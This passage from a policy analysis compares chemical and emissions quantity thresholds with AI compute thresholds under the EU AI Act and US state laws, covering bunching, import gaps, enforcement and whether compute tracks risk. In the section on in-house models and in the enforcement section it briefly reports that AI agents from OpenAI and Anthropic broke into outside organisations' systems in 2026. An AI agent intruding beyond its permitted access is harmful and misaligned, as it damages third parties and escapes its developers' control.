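Until 2020, EPA made these changes by memo, according to the rule that removed the 2024 text (EPA 2025). The seven pollutants in the 2024 rule include mercury, PCBs and dioxins, which EPA also treats more strictly in the Toxics Release Inventory. Congress cancelled the 2024 rule by votes of 52 to 46 and 216 to 212, according to the office of the resolution's sponsor, Senator John Curtis. The law Congress used bars EPA from issuing a substantially similar rule unless Congress authorises it. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Once In Always In Guidance for Major Sources under the Clean Air* (2026) confirms that a major source can now become an area source by bringing both its emissions and potential to emit below the thresholds.

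Supporters of the change argued in the House debate (Congressional Record, 2025) that the old policy penalised plants for investing in cleaner production. For example, a factory with the potential to emit 12 tons of a hazardous solvent might be able to cut this to 6 by switching to another process. Under "once in, always in", it would still have to follow the major-source standard, including its testing and paperwork, so it would have less reason to switch. Under the present rule, it can stop following that standard once it qualifies. Law firms now advise clients of this option, and Williams Mullen's *Is the Once in, Always in Policy Finally Dead* (2025) notes that plants can qualify through either pollution controls or production limits.

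Environmentalists reply that a plant may be below the threshold only because the standard made it cut its emissions. A factory that could emit 40 tons without controls might emit only 4 under the standard. Since that is well below the 10-ton threshold, it could accept a limit of 9 tons, stop being subject to the standard and run its controls less. Its emissions could then legally more than double. *House Votes to Undo Industrial Air Pollution Protections* argues that the standards often push plants below the threshold in this way, and that the 1995 policy kept their emissions from rising back towards it.

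Both arguments are sound, but they concern different plants. EPA could accommodate both by letting a plant leave only if its new limit is no higher than the emissions it achieved under the standard. The first factory could then leave with a limit of 6 tons, and the second with a limit of 4.

### Whether staying below defeats the law

The case for seeing bunching as a success is strongest for air pollution. When the operator of a plant that could release 150 tons accepts an enforceable limit of 95, the neighbours gain a valuable assurance without a long dispute about which technology to install. The threshold gives operators an incentive to accept such limits, and if thousands do, the law reduces pollution at plants that regulators barely have to supervise.

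Much of the reduction may be in permitted rather than actual emissions, since plants near the threshold already emit far less than their permits allow, but a limit still prevents a later increase. The inspectors' findings are a more serious problem, because a plant can get the reward for doing very little if nobody can check its limit. The threshold also creates some unfairness and inefficiency. It gives a plant emitting 95 tons no reason to cut to 60, while a productive plant may turn down orders to avoid reaching 101.

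These objections matter less when the measured quantity closely tracks the harm. If a factory releases less benzene, people breathe less of it. But a facility that drops below a reporting register's threshold may reduce its releases only slightly, while the public loses all information about them. Staying below a compute threshold protects people even less reliably, because a developer can sometimes make an equally capable model with less computation.

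Suppose a developer planned to train a model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations but cuts its compute by a sixth, to just under 10^25, to avoid the EU's duties. At Epoch AI's middle estimate of efficiency gains, better methods would make up the difference in about two months, so the developer may soon have a model as capable as the one it planned without taking on the duties. By contrast, a power plant that cut its pollution by a sixth would give its neighbours some lasting benefit.

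### Whether AI developers bunch

Each of the four ways to get below a chemical threshold has a counterpart in AI. A developer could train with less compute, divide the work among companies or models, choose a favourable way of counting, or not notify the regulator. Favourable counting is a particular worry in the EU, where the Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. A developer whose model took 1.2 × 10^25 operations could report 9 × 10^24 and still be within that margin.

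Public estimates of training compute are too few and too imprecise to show whether developers are bunching below 10^25 or 10^26. Kumar and Manning didn't test for bunching, but their counts illustrate the problem. At the end of 2023, just after negotiators had agreed on the EU threshold, Epoch AI's data included 19 models above 10^24 operations, 4 of which were above 10^25. If the other 15 were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, only one or two would lie between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25. On the same assumption, fewer than three of the about 28 models between 10^25 and 10^26 in April 2025 would lie above 8 × 10^25. With such small numbers, a few extra models just below a threshold could easily be due to chance.

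Measurement error makes the problem worse. Companies rarely disclose the compute behind their closed models, so outsiders infer it from hardware, cost or performance. Epoch AI treats even its more confident estimates as accurate only to within about a factor of three. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations could therefore appear in the data anywhere from 3 × 10^24 to 2.7 × 10^25, and a cluster just below the threshold would be too spread out to detect. By comparison, Ozaltun and colleagues estimate the noise around the threshold in their model of air permits at about 8%, and they have data on tens of thousands of plants.

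It is also hard to predict how many models there would be without the threshold. Kumar and Manning say it is unclear whether any standard statistical curve fits the past distribution of training compute, and that distribution moves upwards every year. They suggest that regulation might make companies less willing to release models above a threshold, but don't estimate the effect.

Developers also have many other reasons to use less compute. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay from about spring 2024, points out that companies usually want to grow, so a threshold based on company size works against their goals, but they already want to cut the cost of compute. A compute threshold adds to that incentive. The essay mentions a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about an eighteenth as many parameters, and describes how the Japanese company Sakana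 AI merged existing open models into a better one with very little new computation. Merging wouldn't help a developer avoid the EU's threshold today, because the Commission counts the compute behind the merged models.

An outsider could easily mistake these motives for avoidance, as two models show. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, using roughly 6.3 × 10^24 operations, not far below the EU's threshold. But on the same day it released a 405-billion-parameter version trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so it clearly wasn't trying to avoid the EU's rules. It made the smaller model for people who wanted something cheaper to run. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, while American export controls limited the chips that Chinese companies could buy.

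If bunching occurs, it will probably involve medium-sized developers in the EU. A leading laboratory planning a run of 10^27 operations would have to cut the run's compute by 99% to stay below the EU's threshold, and would fall far behind its rivals. In the American states, the incentive to stay below 10^26 operations is weaker for smaller companies because of the $500 million revenue floor. A fast-growing company near that figure might have more reason to watch its revenue than its compute.

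The European Commission is better placed than outside researchers to find out whether developers are staying just below the threshold. Providers of general-purpose models have to document their training compute for the authorities even for models below 10^25, so the Commission could ask for the figures and look for a cluster just under the threshold. It could then test a few of those models and designate any that are as capable as the ones above it. Officials in California, New York and Illinois have no such records, because a developer that stays below 10^26 doesn't have to tell them anything.

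## Imports, finished goods and production moved abroad

A factory in Poland and an importer in Rotterdam have the same duties under REACH if each puts 5 tonnes of a flame retardant on the EU market in a year. The European Commission planned this in 2001, when it wrote that importers would share the costs of testing so that the rules did not distort trade. But if the importer brings in television casings with 5 tonnes of flame retardant mixed into the plastic, it usually doesn't have to register the chemical.

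Quantity thresholds also miss substances that smugglers don't declare and factories that move to a country without the law. The EU's compute thresholds have similar gaps, and officials have no customs records to help them find what the thresholds miss.

### Substances inside finished goods

REACH defines an "article" as an object whose shape or surface matters more to its function than its chemical composition does. Firms that make or import articles have three main duties.

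| Duty | Substances | Yearly amount |
|---|---|---|
| Register the substance | Those that the article releases by design, such as the perfume in a scented eraser | More than 1 tonne |
| Notify ECHA | Substances of very high concern that make up more than 0.1% of the article's weight | More than 1 tonne |
| Name the substance to business customers, and to consumers who ask | As for notification | Any amount |

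A firm doesn't have to notify ECHA if it can rule out exposure, or if somebody has already registered the substance for that use. According to the electronics distributor TTI (2015), most manufacturers qualify for the second exception.

Governments disagreed for years about how to calculate the 0.1%. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Articles incorporated as components of a complex product must be notified* (2015) says that the European Commission and ECHA had told companies in 2011 to use the weight of the whole product. Five member states and Norway disagreed, and two French retail federations challenged France's stricter reading. The court agreed with France and ruled that a component that was an article before assembly remains one afterwards, so the percentage applies to each component separately.

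A 70-kilogram washing machine might have a 50-gram brass connector that is 3% lead, which has been on the EU's list of substances of very high concern since 2018. The connector would contain 1.5 grams of lead, or 0.002% of the machine's weight. On the 2011 reading, the machine could contain 70 grams of lead before the seller had to tell anyone. Since the ruling, the limit for the connector has been 0.05 grams, 1,400 times lower, so a shop must tell a customer who asks that the machine contains lead. But the importer wouldn't have to notify ECHA until it brought in about 670,000 machines a year, when the lead would add up to a tonne.

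The ruling is harder on importers than on European manufacturers. A European company that buys the connector from another firm doesn't have to notify ECHA about it, because that duty falls on the firm that made the connector. But an importer of the finished machine counts as the importer of every part. The judges accepted that foreign suppliers may be slow to provide the information, but held that this doesn't remove the duty. The law firm Jones Day (2015) said the ruling seemed unworkable for complex products and warned that governments could enforce it immediately.

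Authorisation has a similar gap. Since February 2015, a factory in the EU has needed permission to use DEHP, a plastic softener that harms reproduction. A company importing plastic goods made with DEHP needed no permission, so a manufacturer could avoid the requirement by moving production abroad. A restriction covering most goods, wherever they were made, took effect only in July 2020.

American law is looser about chemicals in imported articles. A company that imports a new chemical as part of an article doesn't have to send EPA a premanufacture notice, whatever the quantity. EPA can require notice before companies import articles containing a particular chemical for a significant new use, but since 2016 it has first had to find that possible exposure through the article justifies requiring notice. EPA made that finding in 2020 for certain long-chain PFAS in surface coatings.

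EPA can also restrict a chemical in articles outright, but companies may not know which articles contain it. In January 2021, EPA banned the sale of goods containing PIP (3:1), a flame retardant, starting that March. Electronics and machinery companies then told EPA that the chemical was in parts throughout their supply chains and that they needed years to trace it. EPA postponed the ban for most of these goods by more than three years.

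### Refrigerants outside the quota

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the gases in many refrigerators and air conditioners, are powerful greenhouse gases. Since 2015 the EU has limited how much producers and importers may sell, using quotas in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. In 2018 it cut the total to 63% of the starting level, and prices rose several-fold, which made it very profitable to smuggle in gas bought cheaply in China or Turkey.

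The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimated that companies illegally sold HFCs equivalent to 16.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in the EU in 2018, about 16% of that year's quota. The chemical industry's European FluoroCarbons Technical Committee estimated up to 34 million tonnes, about a third of the quota.

Both estimates rely on discrepancies in trade records. The campaigners compared the imports that customs recorded with what the quotas allowed. The industry group compared China's recorded exports to the EU with the EU's recorded imports from China, and added an allowance for gas arriving through neighbouring countries. Some discrepancies arise without smuggling, because a shipment may leave China in December and arrive in January, or pass through Rotterdam on its way to Africa. But customs records also don't capture gas that smugglers label as something else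 or drive across a land border, so the true figure could be higher than the lower estimate. The industry group's figure is an upper limit, given as "up to", and its members lose sales to smugglers, so they have a reason to emphasise the problem. Smuggling was probably substantial in 2018, but these methods can't establish whether it was nearer a tenth of the legal market or a third.

Under the 2014 regulation, the quota system exempted importers of less than 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. That is about 25 kilograms, or two cylinders, of R-404A, a common refrigerant for supermarket freezers. The EU removed the exemption in its 2024 regulation. It had already acted in 2019 against another kind of splitting, in which some owners set up several companies to claim several shares of the quota reserved for newcomers. The Commission began treating companies with the same beneficial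 owner as one applicant.

In 2017, the EU extended its quotas for HFC refrigerants to finished goods. Since then, a company importing air conditioners already filled with HFCs has had to show that a quota covers the gas inside.

### Carbon leakage and the border charge

Carbon leakage happens when a climate law cuts emissions in one place and raises them in another. Economists measure it as a rate:

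leakage rate = rise in emissions abroad ÷ cut in emissions at home

If European steelmakers cut their emissions by 100 tonnes and foreign steelmakers emit 14 tonnes more as a result, the leakage rate is 14%. Branger and Quirion's 2014 survey of models found the same average rate, with most estimates between 5% and 25%. With a charge on imports, the average fell to 6%.

Studies of actual emissions and trade have found less leakage. In *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (2022), Dechezleprêtre and colleagues followed 1,122 companies from 2007 to 2014 and found no evidence that the EU's emissions trading system had made them shift emissions to other regions. Aichele and Felbermayr (2015) did find an effect from the Kyoto Protocol, whose binding targets increased the carbon embodied in countries' imports from countries without targets by about 8%. EU emission allowances were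 cheap for much of 2007 to 2014, and many factories received theirs free, so the 2022 study doesn't show that leakage would stay low at today's prices.

European factories above the 20-megawatt threshold need allowances for their emissions, and since January 2026 the EU has applied a matching charge to imports. Importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity must buy certificates for the emissions from producing these goods, with an adjustment for the free allowances that European producers still receive. The original rules exempted only consignments worth up to €150, which would have required a very large number of small firms to calculate emissions for small shipments of goods such as bolts.

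The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2083* (2025) replaced this exemption with a threshold of 50 tonnes per importer per calendar year, counting steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser together. Electricity and hydrogen have no exemption. Because a small share of importers accounts for nearly all of the trade, the Commission expected the change to exempt about 182,000 importers, or 90% of them, while the charge still covered about 99% of the emissions.

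Weight is only a proxy for emissions. If making a tonne of steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide and making a tonne of cement emits 0.7, an importer of 49 tonnes of steel is exempt despite 98 tonnes of emissions, while an importer of 60 tonnes of cement has to pay for 42. But customs officers already record weight, whereas emissions have to be calculated for each factory.

Unlike most of the chemical laws, the regulation specifies what its threshold has to achieve. By 30 April each year, the Commission must check that the threshold exempts no more than 1% of emissions. It recalculates the threshold using a slightly stricter target, which keeps 99.25% of emissions covered by the regulation, and rounds the result to the nearest ten tonnes. It changes the threshold only if the result differs from the current one by more than 15 tonnes. A 50-tonne threshold therefore changes only if the rounded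 result is 30 tonnes or less, or 70 tonnes or more.

The EU can include the emissions of exempt importers in its total because customs officers record their shipments too. In 1999, by contrast, EPA counted only releases that companies already reported.

### Splitting imports

Counting a whole year's imports together stops a single importer from getting under the threshold by splitting 200 tonnes of steel into small consignments, but the owner could still set up five companies that import 40 tonnes each. REACH would treat those companies separately, as it does the three sister companies that each import 0.9 tonnes of solvent.

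Under the border rules, authorities instead consider why the arrangement exists. They must disregard it if avoiding the threshold was one of its main purposes and it has no valid commercial reason. Suppose an importer reaches 48 tonnes in October, and its owner registers a second company that buys from the same supplier for the same customers. The authorities can add the two companies' imports together and treat the case as a serious infringement. If two sister companies have served different customers for years, each can still import 40 tonnes without paying. This test is fairer than automatically adding up affiliates' imports, but officials must investigate motives, which takes longer than looking up a company's owner.

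The incentive to split imports is strong because an importer of 51 tonnes owes certificates for all 51, while an importer of 50 owes none. The Commission therefore sends national authorities a list of importers above 45 tonnes, which is 90% of the threshold. Once customs officers learn that an unauthorised importer has passed 50 tonnes, they stop its imports until it obtains authorisation or the year ends. The importer also faces a penalty based on the emissions from all its imports that year, though authorities can reduce the penalty if the importer exceeded the threshold by no more than 10%.

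The EU's carbon border charge also has a gap for finished goods. It covers steel sheet and screws but not a washing machine made from them, so an appliance maker can avoid it by moving assembly abroad. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the charge to about 180 products that contain a lot of steel or aluminium.

### Foreign models on the EU market

The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based and wherever they trained it, so moving a training run from Paris to Texas doesn't change a developer's duties. The 10^25 threshold works like REACH's rules on imported substances in this respect, and better than the emissions trading system did before it had a border charge.

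REACH makes an importer inside the EU responsible, unless the foreign manufacturer appoints an only representative. The AI Act puts the duty on the foreign developer, which must appoint a representative in the EU. A developer that ignores the Act may have no office, staff or assets there.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market. A laboratory in Hangzhou can therefore become a provider in the EU without having any customers there. Freshfields notes that developers of free, open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, but people who have already downloaded it will keep their copies, and nobody has a list of those people.

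Some developers exclude the EU in their licences. Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan models, for example, doesn't apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. According to Freshfields, if a developer clearly excludes the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the model's provider instead. The Commission then has a company within reach, much as ECHA does with an importer. But that company has to document training it didn't carry out, and it may not know how much compute the developer used.

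When a European uses a chatbot running on servers in Virginia, the model never enters the EU, but the Commission still counts this as placing the model on the market. Remote access is easier to control than a download, because the developer can switch it off for European users and has a commercial reason to cooperate.

A model that its developer uses only in-house is a harder case. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's report, an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that such models may still fall under the Act. The Act's preamble excludes purely internal uses only if they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Lawyers quoted by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under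 human direction’*, however, say that an exemption for research puts testing outside the Act. If they are right, a developer could run a dangerous model on its own servers for months, putting European companies at risk, before the EU's main duties began. This problem has no close equivalent under REACH, because a chemical that stays in an American laboratory rarely harms anyone in Europe.

Hodge's *Fears grow over companies' use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (2026) reports that regulators worry about companies unknowingly using Chinese models built into other software. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) describes a large and growing trade. For example, Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its software for managing products, and the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% after switching to DeepSeek.

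The AI Act requires a model's provider to give documentation to the companies that build on it. Those companies must tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, but generally not which model it uses. REACH's rule on articles would be a good one to copy. A software supplier would have to name every general-purpose model in its product to business customers, and to consumers who ask. As with the brass connector, the duty would apply however small the model's part in the product was. Naming a model takes little effort, and a company could then check whether the model's developer had complied with the Act.

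The Commission can demand a developer's compute figure, but until the developer answers, officials have to rely on outside estimates. Magic's comparison with DeepSeek V4 Pro implies that the Chinese model's pre-training took very roughly 5 × 10^24 operations. If that estimate is accurate to within a factor of three, the true figure is between 1.7 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^25, so the model could be above or below the EU threshold. Reinforcement learning and private synthetic data would add to the total.

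The Commission can avoid this problem with downloadable models, which are easier to test even though they are the hardest to withdraw. It can run the model itself, test its capabilities, and decide whether to designate it. It needs the developer's cooperation to do the same with a closed model.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission has used its new powers mainly to request information. Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Officials expected providers to have already checked whether their models met the criteria for systemic risk and to have appointed a representative.

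Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use. More than 30 companies, including developers that had not published the required summary of their training data, received questions about copyright. A company that doesn't answer receives a second request, and can be fined if it ignores that one too.

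In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU, information it would need to begin a recall.

OpenAI and Anthropic have received the most attention because their AI agents broke into outside organisations during the summer. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Constantin, Euronews, 2026) reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked for more detail, including the number of incidents and where they had affected the EU (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). By early December, none of these reports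 described a fine, an order to withdraw a model or a dispute over a compute figure.

Developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. This includes many models that European companies have already downloaded, such as DeepSeek's V3 and the original Llama 3.1 models.

The Commission also has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. National authorities, which will supervise many of the products that contain AI models, are further behind. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March 2026 only eight member states had named the single contact point due the previous August.

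In November several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk's summary, they objected that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as compute use.

Investigators could question refrigerant importers' declarations because customs services in two countries had recorded the same trade. Verifying a developer's compute figure also requires a second set of records. These could come from cloud companies' bills or from chip sales, but a foreign developer's records are usually outside the EU. The Commission could ask for them as a condition of accepting the developer's figure, starting with models whose training compute outsiders estimate to be close to the 10^25 threshold.

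## Whether risk rises with compute as it does with tonnage

Checking a developer's compute figure is worth the trouble only if the figure has something to do with danger. Chemical law has a fairly clear account of that link. Toxicologists separate hazard, the harm a substance does at a given dose, from exposure, the dose people actually get:

risk = harm per unit of dose × dose per person × number of people

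Tonnage under REACH is mainly a proxy for exposure. Companies learn about hazard separately, from the tests that a high tonnage triggers. Training compute is a proxy for what a model can do, which is much closer to hazard. The AI laws copied the form of a tonnage threshold, but they therefore use it to estimate a different part of risk.

### How well pounds predict risk

The US Toxics Release Inventory lists releases in pounds a year. *Access to Interpretable Data to Support Disproportionate Health Risks from Industrial Releases* points out that nobody can compare such a figure with a safe limit in milligrams per cubic metre of air. EPA built the Risk-Screening Environmental Indicators (RSEI) model to relate the two.

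RSEI first multiplies each release by a weight for the chemical's toxicity, which depends on whether people breathe or swallow it. *Industrial point source emissions and incident breast and lung cancers*, a study of factory emissions in and around Virginia, used this "modeled hazard" instead of pounds. According to *Day time, night time, over time*, RSEI then divides the country into half-mile cells and uses wind, terrain and chimney height to estimate the release's effect on each cell up to 30 miles away. Factoring in the number of people in each cell gives a risk score.

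Three invented factories show how the ranking can change at each step.

| Factory | Pounds released | Toxicity weight | Pounds × toxicity | Exposure factor | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, in a town | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
| B, in a desert | 10,000 | 50 | 500,000 | 0.1 | 50,000 |
| C, in a city | 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 | 2 | 400,000 |

A ranks first by pounds, B by toxicity-weighted pounds and C by risk.

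Real chemicals differ by more than this. By EPA's estimates, inhaled ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment, is at least 380 times as potent a carcinogen as inhaled benzene. A plant releasing 1,000 pounds of ethylene oxide can therefore create as much cancer risk for the same people as one releasing 380,000 pounds of benzene. The inventory has the same reporting thresholds for both.

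How much a ranking by pounds reveals depends on how widely amounts and toxicities vary. If they vary independently, then on a logarithmic scale:

share of hazard explained by amount = (spread of amounts)² ÷ [(spread of amounts)² + (spread of toxicities)²]

If amounts typically differ tenfold and toxicities a hundredfold, their standard deviations in powers of ten are 1 and 2, and amount explains 1² ÷ (1² + 2²), or 20%, of the variation in hazard.

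Canada's pollutant register also lacks data on the chemical properties of the more than 300 pollutants it covers. *Risk‐based prioritization of organic substances in the Canadian National Pollutant Release Inventory* (Berthiaume, Arnot and Toose, 2022) therefore combines ten years of reported releases for 198 substances with toxicity data and a model of how each substance moves through the environment.

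Modelled scores don't measure risk directly either. RSEI scores have no units, and adding them up treats quite different illnesses as amounts of the same thing. Factories below the reporting threshold get no score.

Tonnage does limit exposure, however, because people can't take in more of a substance than somebody made. If a company made 900 kilograms in a year, just under the REACH threshold, and all of it reached the EU's 450 million people in equal shares, each person would get 2 milligrams. That dose would be harmless for most substances but disastrous for the most potent dioxins.

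### What training compute stands for

| | Chemicals | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Toxicity per gram | What the model can do each time someone uses it |
| Exposure | Amount that reaches people, and how many people | Number of users and copies, and what the model has access to |
| Legal trigger | Tonnes a year, mainly a guide to exposure | Operations in training, mainly a guide to hazard |

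A company that doubles its benzene output has twice as much of the same toxic chemical, whereas a developer that doubles the compute used to train a model still gets one model, but a different and probably more capable one. Uranium enrichment is a closer analogy, because more processing in centrifuges can turn reactor fuel into weapons material.

REACH can ignore the hazard of most chemicals below 1 tonne because the small quantity limits exposure, but a small amount of training compute doesn't limit how far a model spreads. A developer can train a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold, and serve it to hundreds of millions of people. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can make more copies.

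More compute can also make a model safer in some ways. Heim and Koessler note that more capable models may make fewer mistakes and be harder to manipulate, but that there isn't enough data to show whether this outweighs the added danger. Hooker (2024) points out in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that a threshold treats two models with the same compute alike, even if their risks differ because only one has had safety training.

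Some thresholds in European law do measure exposure. The Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The AI Act gives exposure a weaker role, as one criterion the Commission considers when deciding whether to designate a model below 10^25 operations. The criterion is the model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high if the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This user threshold is much closer in purpose to a tonnage band than the compute threshold is.

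### Two defences of the comparison

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that a first filter, like the 100-tonne band in REACH, only has to identify what needs testing. Heim and Koessler compare such a filter with the first step of EPA's ecological risk assessments, which checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. The assessment continues only if it does. Koessler and colleagues describe how regulators or companies could then decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which model abilities would raise risk above that level, and test for those abilities.

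This reply answers most of the objection that compute is a crude measure. But the steps in REACH complement each other in a way that the AI steps don't. Tonnage roughly indicates exposure, the tests measure hazard, and the chemical safety report combines the two. With AI, compute roughly indicates ability, and the evaluations measure ability better. Neither step covers exposure, so the developer's risk assessment has to.

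The other defence is that costly models tend to be widely used, so compute indicates exposure. Heim and Koessler treat a model's capabilities as a sign of how many people will use it and how heavily they will rely on it. This makes commercial sense, since a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model needs many customers to recover the cost.

But models trained with more compute are not always more widely used. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with only a third of the compute that triggers the EU threshold, but in January 2025 the company's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 the next month as its largest model so far, but withdrew it from outside developers that summer because a cheaper model did similar work. A company may also keep its most capable model for its own staff.

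Transformer objects that user numbers track a model's performance less well than compute does, and that regulators can count users only after release. The delay is a drawback, but a law could use compute before release and user numbers afterwards. User numbers don't need to track performance if the aim is to estimate exposure.

### Compute as a predictor of ability

The argument that risk rises with compute has three steps. More training compute lowers a model's loss, lower loss usually means better abilities, and better abilities usually mean more risk. Heim and Koessler accept that none of these correlations is perfect. If each were 0.9 and the errors were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73. Compute would then explain about half the variation in risk.

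Compute is most strongly linked to loss, a measure of a model's prediction error. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, states that compute is also strongly correlated with capabilities for a given type of model. Caputo (2025) adds that regulators can use this relationship to predict roughly how big an advance a planned model will be, and prepare for it.

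Hooker objects to the step from predicting a model's loss to predicting its particular abilities. Researchers have predicted coding performance fairly well across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities improve erratically, and many of the supposed scaling laws rest on fewer than 100 models. A regulator that wants to know when models will be able to help with a biological weapon needs a long-range forecast of a specific ability, which is the kind researchers are worst at making.

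Hooker also lists smaller models that beat larger ones, such as Llama 3 8B, which does better than Falcon 180B with about a fifth of the training compute.

The formula for pounds and toxicity helps explain how both sides can cite good evidence. Suppose developers differ in efficiency by a spread of 0.5 orders of magnitude, or about threefold. Among models of all sizes, with a spread in compute of 1.5 orders of magnitude, compute explains 90% of the variation in capability. Among models close to a threshold, with a spread of only 0.2, it explains about 14%. These spreads are invented, but the first result is close to the 80% to 90% that Mertens and colleagues attributed to compute at the frontier. Compute can distinguish a leading model from a student project, but it is a poor guide to whether a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is more capable than one trained with 0.8 × 10^25. *The California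 Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes the general point that most risks vary continuously, while thresholds divide companies sharply.

### What reinforcement learning changed

In 2024, when the stages after pre-training still added little compute, Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, if at all.

In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that by mid-2025 industry observers put post-training at 10% to 20% of a model's total compute. xAI's presentation of Grok 4 in July 2025 showed reinforcement learning using about as much compute as pre-training.

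A threshold can account for this growth if it includes the compute used at every stage, as the EU and the American states do. Excluding everything after pre-training, as Heim and Koessler suggested, would now leave out a lot of compute.

A harder problem is that an operation used for reinforcement learning can add far more ability than one used for pre-training. DeepSeek reported that turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 cost $294,000, about 5% of what it reported for V3's training. V3 scored 39% on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for strong American school students, and R1 scored 80%. Total compute hardly changed and stayed well below 10^25 operations.

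Even at the largest developers, a more capable model may not take more compute to train. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was clearly better.

Compute still contributes a great deal to capability, but it has become less reliable as a regulator's only measure. Caputo saw growing evidence in early 2025 that the era of ever-larger pre-training runs was ending. However, OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, and according to David Sacks, leading runs have reached about 10^27 operations.

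### Computation at the time of use

A developer or a user can also get more out of a finished model by running it for longer. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning, or make many attempts and keep the best. If it solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then:

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds at a task 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a more than 99% chance in 500. Repeated attempts help an attacker only if they can tell which one worked. An attacker can usually check whether an exploit gives access to a computer, but checking a pathogen's design takes a laboratory, so extra attempts probably increase the danger from hacking more than the danger from biological attacks.

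Repeated attempts can take far less computation than training. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, 500 attempts of 10,000 tokens take about 10^18 operations, a ten-millionth of a training run of 10^25.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU and American thresholds don't count computation at the time of use. This is true of ordinary use, but the EU does count computation spent running a model to write private training data. The paper suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and the reduction will differ by task.

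Extra running time doesn't help if a model has no chance of solving a problem, however many attempts it makes. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that many techniques reach a plateau, so a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual computation might be unable to use most of it. It suggests keeping a threshold of 10^26 for pre-training and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose later training lets them benefit from long reasoning. The lower threshold would have covered R1. But reasoning training is now so common that this threshold would apply to most serious models and, in practice, replace the higher one.

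Another possibility is to count the computation at the time of use. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) favours including it in any measure of performance, and cites a report that about four operations go into running models for every one that goes into training. The total has two parts:

computation in use = operations per answer × number of answers

The number of operations a model uses per answer affects what it can do, so it is part of the hazard. The number of answers measures exposure. A company that gives ten billion short answers at 10^14 operations each uses 10^24 operations in total, as does a company that uses 10^20 operations on each of 10,000 very hard problems. The first company has a mass-market chatbot, while the second may be looking for weaknesses in software.

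The compute used to run a model each year is still a closer counterpart to tonnage than training compute is. It rises and falls with the number of people using the model, and cloud companies already record it for billing. This measure wouldn't cover models that people download and run on their own machines.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) gives further reasons not to rely on compute when regulating AI agents. The gains from extra computation vary with the task and the model, and an agent can store intermediate results for another agent to use later, which separates the computation from the act it made possible. The paper would base regulation on how far an agent operates without human involvement. This measure is more closely tied to the danger than compute is, but a regulator can't estimate it before training.

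### Hooker's moving index

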